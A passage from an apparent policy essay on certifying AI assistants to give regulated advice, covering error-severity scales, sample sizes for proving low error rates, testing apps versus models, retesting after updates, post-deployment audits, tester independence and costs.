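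Graders also need a severity scale based on what happens to a person who follows the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 29% of English answers to ordinary questions fell short. They treat the 12% that were inaccurate or outdated as capable of seriously misleading voters, and most of the rest as merely incomplete. But by their own definition, a voter who follows an incomplete answer could miss a deadline or have her ballot rejected. Under a 15% limit, the assistants as a group would pass if incomplete answers were excluded and fail if they were counted.

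An older test of voting questions, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, had expert raters consider harm as well as accuracy. A regulator's scale could have four levels:

- Minor: the user wastes a little time, for example by filling in the wrong form.
- Moderate: she loses money or time but can correct the mistake.
- Serious: she loses something she can't easily get back, such as her home or a right to appeal.
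- Critical: she could die or suffer a permanent injury.

Before the test, a panel could decide how bad a mistake on each question could be. Graders would then find it harder to excuse a dangerous omission in an otherwise good answer.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant answers n independent questions in one category without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

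Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free answers in each category. If an error is so serious that only one in 5,000 answers may contain it, the test needs 15,000 error-free answers. The voting test had 15 ordinary questions per state in each language, so even an assistant that got all 15 right could have a true error rate as high as 18% in that state.

A test that allows no serious errors also fails many assistants that meet the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a serious error. A longer test can allow a few errors and still show that the rate is below 1%.

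| Questions in the category | Serious errors allowed | Chance that an assistant with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

In every row, an assistant with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so users face the same risk of a bad assistant getting through. The extra questions mainly protect developers of good products. It would be reasonable to offer the short test by default and let developers pay for the long one.

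Comparing two systems takes more questions still. The number for each system is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To distinguish error rates of 2% and 3%, each system must answer about 3,800 questions.

Asking both systems the same questions can reduce the number needed, because only questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart. If the systems share most of their errors, so that both are wrong on 1.5% of the questions, about 1,600 questions are enough.

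Few published tests are this large. The 600 public AA-Omniscience questions average 100 per domain, so a score of 50% in law would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Jackson and colleagues consider the public set too small for results by domain. In the voting test, GPT-5.5 gave 134 accurate and complete English answers out of 150 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 126, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

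These formulas assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health test came from only 60 patient descriptions in 16 variations each, and a model that misjudges an asthma attack in one variation will probably misjudge it in others. The number of independent questions that such a test is worth is:

responses / [1 + (variations − 1) × r]

The correlation r measures how similar the results are within one description. If r is 0.5, the 960 responses provide about as much information as 113 independent ones. Without adjusting for this correlation, a developer could reach 300 error-free answers by rewording 20 easy questions.

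Testing more categories also makes an assistant more likely to pass some by chance. Suppose an assistant has a serious error rate of exactly 1% in each of 80 categories and answers 300 questions in each. It will pass about four categories by chance. Using new questions to retest the categories it passed would catch most of these.

### Testing the product as well as the model

The answers people get depend on both the model and the app around it. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six assistants through developer interfaces, which let other companies' software send questions to a model. They acknowledge that these interfaces may lack the consumer apps' instructions, content filters and election safeguards, so voters may see different answers.

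Meta offered no similar interface, so analysts entered the questions by hand. The researchers caution that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the others.

A chatbot product can be more reliable than the model inside it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with Democracy Works to display reliable voting information when Americans ask about voting. ChatGPT could similarly display an official leaflet when users ask about drug doses. A test of the model alone wouldn't measure the benefit of this display or reveal faults in it.

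The reasoning setting used in testing also matters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which reflects the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but only the low setting is suitable for a permission that covers ordinary users. Fortune reports that the scores on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", so someone with a free account can't assume she will get answers of that quality.

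Testers should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise, and the permission should name the app, the model version and the settings. To save money, testers could put most questions through the developer interface alone and a random 300 through both the interface and the app. If the serious errors differ between the two, they would have to repeat the whole test in the app. The permission wouldn't cover another company's app built on the same model, which might have different instructions and no safeguards.

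### Trials with users

Even a good product can fail if people leave out facts or ignore the right suggestion, as many did in the Oxford trial. Permission to advise the public should therefore require a user trial. For housing law, researchers could give participants a tenancy agreement and an eviction notice, have some use the assistant and the rest use whatever they normally would, and score what they decide to do.

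If 40% of the control group make the right decision, a trial needs about 385 people per group to detect a rise to 50%, and about 1,500 to detect a rise to 45%. Detecting an increase in seriously harmful decisions from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 per group. User trials are therefore much better at showing whether an assistant helps than at finding rare, serious harms, which question sets can test for far more cheaply.

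Governments can run studies of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how using AI to find political information affected people's knowledge of key issues, and summarised the study in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* Permission to give regulated advice would need a more demanding measure than knowledge, since a tenant can know the law better after using a chatbot and still miss the deadline.

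A trial takes too long to repeat for every new model. One a year might be enough, plus another whenever the developer substantially changes how the assistant asks questions or presents its advice.

### Retesting after updates

An update meant to improve one thing can affect another. In October 2025, OpenAI updated how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and chance may explain part of them, but a regulator would want to know if accuracy on questions about drug doses fell by a similar amount.

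Developers update their models often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the first and came out on 7 October, and the addendum for the second is dated 29 October. Evaluators who ran a full evaluation after every update would always be behind. They could instead run a shorter test of the most dangerous categories after each update, and repeat the full evaluation only when a new model comes out or the short test's results get worse.

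The regulator has to count failed attempts as well as successful ones. An assistant with a true serious error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a serious error. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one does the same is about 40%, even if none is better than the original. Developers should have to register every attempt in advance, and repeated attempts should face new questions and a stricter standard.

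### Watching what happens in use

Passing a test doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. OpenAI says of its own alignment tests, in the Astra card's change log, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A permission would therefore need to include some way to find mistakes after the assistant is in use.

Incident reports are the cheapest form of evaluation. Users, pharmacists, courts and housing advisers could report serious errors, and the rules could require the developer to report any it learns about within a few days. Reports are good for spotting new faults, such as an outdated deadline that starts to mislead many people. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported. A well-known product may also attract more reports because more people use it.

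Random audits of real conversations would provide an error rate. The regulator would choose the conversations at random so that the developer couldn't pick good ones. Software would remove names, addresses and account details, and experts would grade the conversations on a secure system that let them export only their grades. Some privacy risk would remain, because the conversations cover illnesses, debts and disputes, and a rare disease or an unusual court case can identify someone without a name.

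Asking users for permission to read their conversations would protect them better, but those who agree may ask about less sensitive subjects than those who refuse. An audit could check for this by comparing the topics and length of the two groups' conversations, without anyone reading those of people who refused. Auditors could also ask willing users a few weeks later what they did with the advice, since a transcript rarely shows whether somebody missed a deadline.

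Audits are a poor way to find very rare mistakes. If a mistake occurs in one conversation in 10,000, auditors would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours. A good reporting system would probably find the mistake sooner.

### Who runs the tests and what they publish

Developers know their products best and already run many tests, but they also choose which results to publish. GPT-6 Astra shows why a regulator can't rely on those results. According to Fortune, OpenAI changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, then changed it back to 4.2%. Its spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points". Noise of that size may be harmless when comparing coding scores, but it is larger than the 2% hallucination rate.

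The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and doesn't include the number of test items. That number determines how precise the measured rate is. With 500 items, a measured rate of 4.2% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 6%. With 10,000 items, the range is 3.8% to 4.6%. To tell 2% from 4.2% reliably, OpenAI would need nearly 1,000 items per model. A test of the same name appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, so the company could show its progress clearly if it published the size of the test and how it chose the cases.

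Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, thinks last-minute changes to scores are normal but wants companies to report what they changed in the assessment. The record published for a permission should give the number of questions and serious errors in each category, the product and settings tested, how closely the graders agreed, and every failed attempt. Publishing this would not reveal the held-out questions.

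Outside testers would be more credible if the developer didn't choose them. A testing company that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Professional bodies can supply expert graders, but lawyers might grade a chatbot too harshly because it competes with them. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* suggests that an independent public agency could oversee audits of voting advice. Until a country has one, governments or chatbot companies could give universities and civil society groups the money and data to do the work.

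The best arrangement is probably for developers to pay a levy based on how many people use their products, and for the regulator to choose the testers. Developers would then fund the evaluation but couldn't switch testers after a bad result. A small firm that wants permission for one task would pay little. Taxpayers could fund research on the questions and grading methods that all the tests would share.

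### Cost and delay

The table gives rough costs for 80 categories, assuming two experts each spend ten minutes on every answer and charge $150 an hour. It also gives the time needed if 200 experts each grade for 30 hours a week.

| | 300 questions per category | 3,000 questions per category |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 24,000 | 240,000 |
| Expert hours | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost | $1.2 million | $12 million |
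| Time | 1.3 weeks | 13 weeks |

If each expert took an hour per answer, about the pace of the HalluHard annotators, all the hours and costs would be six times as high. An automated judge could cut them sharply if experts graded only the answers it failed and a random sample of the rest. The largest developers could afford even the most expensive version. The delay is a bigger problem, because a developer might release another model before the graders finished.

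Delaying a new version can also harm users. Suppose the new version cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, and the assistant answers ten million questions a week. Holding it back for 13 weeks would give users 1.3 million more wrong answers. A regulator that counts only the errors of the products it approves would overlook this harm.

A provisional permission would reduce the delay. A new version could go into use after passing the short test and doing at least as well as the old one on the same questions. It would lose its permission if it later failed the full test. This is too risky for drug doses, where a new fault could kill someone before the graders found it. For those questions, the developer could keep using the old version until the full test was finished. Anthropic already sends some questions to a different Claude model when a safety filter flags them, so sending dose questions to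 the old version should be technically feasible.
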